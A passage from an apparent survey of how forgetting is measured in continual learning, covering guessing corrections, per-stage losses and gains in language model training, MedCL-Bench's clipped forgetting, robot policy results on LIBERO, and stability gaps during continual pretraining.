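and subtract this from F, replacing a negative result with zero. The estimate for gains is the same expression, so the correction normally leaves the difference between gains and losses unchanged. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, they say, the correction reduces a loss of 10% to about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.

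The correction can also be much too small. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right would have learned 600 answers and picked the other 400 at random, getting 100 of those right. If it forgot nothing but picked at random again, 75 of those 100 answers would become wrong. The formula subtracts only 30, because it applies the overall error rate of 30% to these 100 questions, while random picks are wrong 75% of the time. The other 45 would be wrongly counted as forgetting.

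Real models don't seem to make fresh guesses each time they are tested, though. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the last round of training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. After the correction, it had lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. At its level of accuracy, fresh guesses on four-option questions would have left a loss and a gain of about 3% each. Testing one model twice would give a better estimate of this noise, since the researchers sampled answers with some randomness.

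### Losses at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to about 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives the range of corrected totals at each stage, as percentages. Reasoning training here means training on worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers.

| Stage | Models | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
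| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

They conclude that most of these pipelines cause low to moderate forgetting, less than much of the continual-learning literature suggests. Larger models tended to forget less. In one family trained on a small set of reasoning examples, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion parameters to 3.9% with 32 billion. They found no single factor that explains the wide range in the last row.

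Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-14B shows how much a total score can hide. The next table reports accuracy as (k · a − 1)/(k − 1), expressed as a percentage, where a is raw accuracy and k is the number of answer choices, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Category | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal arts | 78.6 | 78.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
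| Mathematics | 57.9 | 73.8 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Language | 59.2 | 54.0 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Knowledge | 76.9 | 57.9 | 23.4 | 5.1 |
| Total | 69.7 | 71.3 | 8.0 | 8.9 |

The total rose by 1.6 points although the knowledge score fell by 19. The liberal arts score hardly changed, because about one answer in twenty went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right.

The category names can be misleading. "Knowledge" includes a test of counting objects, and "culture", where losses were often large, consists only of questions about sports and film recommendations. The researchers also grouped subtests that showed similar trends, which makes the differences between categories look larger.

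Some of the largest losses may come mostly from answer format rather than lost knowledge. Two models trained on code reasoning lost 17.7% and 14.9%, and they often put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring software could miss them. Models pretrained further on code also seemed to forget much more when the prompt lacked worked examples of the answer format. An answer in the wrong format still fails the user, but a better prompt may be enough to fix it.

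### The output layer and the features behind it

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 text-classification tasks. They applied the backward transfer (BWT) formula to three kinds of score. The first came from the model's own output layer, the second came from a new linear classifier trained on the model's frozen features, and the third measured how well those features separated the classes without any trained classifier.

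With plain fine-tuning, generative models lost an average of 86.7 points at the output layer. With new classifiers, backward transfer (BWT) was close to zero for most models and methods. The third score usually fell between the two, which suggests that the features had changed but still held much of the old information.

Kim and colleagues then froze the features and retrained only the output layer. Average accuracy after plain fine-tuning rose from 11.1% to 74.7%, and accuracy after L2KD, a distillation method, rose from 40.7% to 95.6%. Joint training reached 96.4%. They could retrain the layer on each old task's data just before testing that task, so these scores don't show how a usable continual learner would perform. Adapting the layer to one task at a time may also remove confusion between tasks. A more realistic version, with about one stored example per class, still raised the average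 accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 23.8 points.

Kim and colleagues make a separate objection that average accuracy rewards retention much more than learning the current task, because after T tasks, T − 1 of its T terms come from earlier tasks. With ten tasks, the newest counts for 10%. In an average over one new skill and 99 old benchmarks, it would count for 1%. The objection is right about the newest task, but average accuracy still reflects learning over the whole sequence, because each earlier term also depends on how well the model first learned that task.

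### Forgetting by task family

*MedCL-Bench* prevents gains on one task from cancelling losses on another. It trains a model on ten biomedical text tasks from five families, including question answering and the extraction of relations between drugs, genes and diseases. If a_post is the accuracy just after learning a task and a_end the accuracy after all ten, the forgetting of that task is

max(a_post − a_end, 0).

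If one task loses 10 points and another gains 10, the average change is zero, but the average clipped forgetting is 5 points because clipping counts the gain as zero. Lost and gained answers within a task still cancel in clipped forgetting, unlike in the count by Harmon and colleagues.

Clipping also makes noise look like forgetting. If true performance doesn't change on any task but the measured changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the clipped values average 0.8 points. Errors of that size are plausible because each task has at most 500 test examples. The benchmark publishes the unclipped values too, which makes this bias easier to spot.

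Forgetting was largest in the multi-label family, where the model must assign several topics to an article, and usually smaller in question answering and relation extraction. But the multi-label family contains only one dataset, and an answer counts as correct only if the whole set of topics is right. Accuracy on it can therefore fall almost to zero, whereas a model that has forgotten a yes/no task but still answers yes or no will score around 50%. The difference between families may be due as much to scoring as to the kind of task.

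The table shows the range over the benchmark's eight task orders for T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters.

| Method | Final average accuracy (%) | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.4–36.2 | −57.7 to −31.7 |
| EWC | 41.3–56.2 | −33.8 to −17.1 |
| Replay | 58.1–63.6 | −16.4 to −5.3 |
| GEM | 66.8–73.7 | −6.9 to −1.3 |
| Small added modules (adapters) | 72.0–73.3 | – |
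| Joint training | 75.2–77.0 | – |

Replay had its best backward transfer (BWT) in a task order where its final average accuracy (ACC) was 58.8%, the third-lowest of the eight orders. These two values imply a learning accuracy of only about 64% in that order, compared with about 72% in the order with the highest final average.

These results may not carry over to other language models. In a comparison that used a single task order, GEM's final average was 68.8% with T5-base but 38.2% with Qwen-0.6B. The larger models were tested only in that order, so their sensitivity to task order is unknown.

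*MedCL-Bench* also reports "transition shock", the change in average accuracy from one task boundary to the next. In this measure, high accuracy on an easy new task can hide losses on old ones. If accuracy on each of three old tasks falls from 60% to 50% and the new task reaches 90%, the average stays at 60% and the shock is zero.

### Robot policies under changed conditions

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tests them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. After the model learns each new task, the paper measures how far the success rate on each earlier task has dropped since just after the model learned it. It averages these drops for each task, then takes the mean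 across tasks. The result is called negative backward transfer (NBT), and positive values mean forgetting.

With about 20% of the old data in memory, a pretrained model called Pi0 had an average NBT of −1.6 points, meaning it improved slightly on old tasks. A small policy trained from scratch lost 24.5 points. Like BWT, NBT can look good for a policy that learned little. In another comparison, Pi0 had an NBT of −3.2 points and a success rate of 86.3% with pretraining, and an NBT of −3.9 points and a success rate of 65.5% without it. These success rates were measured just after each task was learned, so they don't include later forgetting. A run without replay had a success rate of 96.4% but then lost an average of 75.2 points.

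Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the Pi0 experiment with 1,000 stored frames per task, then tested the same tasks under seven kinds of change: camera position, lighting, background, sensor noise, the robot's starting position, object layout and instruction wording. The table gives success rates in per cent and NBT in points, and averages the results under the seven changes.

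| Suite | Success after learning, standard | NBT, standard | Success after learning, changed | NBT, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79 | 2.6 | 52 | 40 |
| Object | 91 | −0.5 | 64 | 48 |
| Goal | 72 | −1.7 | 47 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56 | −3.6 | 18 | 16 |

The gap between the two success rates already exists just after the policy learns each task, so it is not forgetting. NBT under changed conditions starts from the lower rate, so it measures the success lost during later training. That loss was often almost complete after one or two more tasks.

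The policy appears to forget least on LIBERO-10 only because it had so little success there to lose. The formula also counts forgetting on the last task as zero. Without that zero, the average loss is about 47 points on Goal and 18 on LIBERO-10, roughly all of the policy's initial success under changed conditions.

Ruiz and colleagues suspect that replay narrows what the policy can handle, because the stored examples all come from standard conditions. They did not test this with more varied examples. Linear models that predicted the robot's hand position from the features in standard scenes failed in changed scenes, but new linear models trained on the changed scenes recovered much of the accuracy. As in the text-classification experiments, the information may survive in a form the rest of the network can no longer use.

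The evidence comes from one model, one replay method and one random seed. Some combinations of task and condition have only four test scenes, so a single success changes the success rate by 25 percentage points. The averages are more reliable than a minimum taken over individual combinations would be.

### Temporary drops in continual pretraining

These studies test models only at the ends of tasks or training stages, so they would miss a drop that recovered in between. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) detected a temporary fall in medical scores because it tested its language models at regular intervals during training on medical text. The same pattern appeared in models of various sizes, and in general abilities when the models were trained on a general text collection.

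This differs from the stability gap in image classifiers because the score that drops measures the ability the training is meant to improve. Min-ACC covers only earlier tasks, so it would reflect this drop only if the model's existing medical ability counted as an earlier task.

Recent studies show little about how deep or common such drops are. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) adds a fixed reference set to monitor how far a model drifts, but tests the model only after each of three tasks. *MedCL-Bench* also tests at task boundaries, as do Kim and colleagues. Harmon and colleagues cite work from 2025 on "temporal forgetting", in which a model fails problems that earlier checkpoints (saved copies from the same run) had solved. This shows losses during training, but failing a problem at the end is not necessarily evidence of a temporary drop.

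*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) finds that benchmark scores fluctuate between checkpoints in ordinary pretraining, and measures this over the last fifth of a 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints. These fluctuations are not a stability gap, because no new task has started, but they would lower a minimum taken over checkpoints. A drop after a change of data therefore has to be larger than these fluctuations to count as evidence of a stability gap.

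The learning rate also complicates these measurements. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints from a long pretraining run did consistently worse than models that had completed a shorter run on the same amount of text, partly because the checkpoints' learning rate had not yet come down. Hou and colleagues' recipe for continual pretraining raises the learning rate again at the start, so part of an early drop in performance could come from the higher rate and disappear once the rate falls.

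Widely spaced or averaged measurements can hide a drop. One comparison in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) covers eleven points in a run, but the first is a sixth of the way through, and most scores are for averages of four checkpoints. Wide spacing also leaves the length of a delay uncertain in *Learning to Read Out* (2026). At step 512 of pretraining, a probe could detect from a model's features whether subject and verb agreed, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. The answers had improved by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, so the delay appears at only one checkpoint.

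### The lowest score across different benchmarks

The lowest final task accuracy is easy to interpret when all tasks have the same number of classes. Language model benchmarks differ in the number of answer options, so the lowest raw score may simply come from the test with the lowest chance accuracy. For example, correcting for guessing reduces an accuracy of 60% on yes/no questions to 20%, and 40% on a ten-option test to 33%. The correction therefore changes the worst task from the ten-option test to the yes/no questions.

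The correction multiplies sampling error by k/(k − 1), which doubles it for yes/no questions but adds only about 11% with ten options. The lowest corrected score is therefore more likely to come from a small yes/no test by chance. The correction also assumes that a model without knowledge guesses among the valid options, but a model that answers in the wrong format can score below zero.

The ability with the lowest score may not be the one that dropped the most, even when all scores are on a common scale. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-14B had its lowest corrected score in language, at 54.0, though language had lost only 5.2 points. Knowledge dropped the most but still finished higher, at 57.9. Language is therefore the first ability to check if every ability must reach a certain level, even though knowledge is more relevant to judging the update.

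*MedCL-Bench* handles different scales by recasting all its tasks as classification and scoring them by accuracy, although the original papers also used other measures. The tasks then share a unit, but their chance levels and the strictness of their scoring still differ. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, has no fixed upper limit, so it must be compared with a reference model before it can be included in a minimum across tasks, much as *ARROW*'s game scores need a reference.

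Taking the minimum over single questions does not help, because almost any update will turn at least one right answer wrong and the minimum will be zero. Counting the answers that change from right to wrong is more informative. For whole benchmarks, evaluators could set a lowest acceptable score for each one before the update and list those that fall below it. This requires no common scale across benchmarks.
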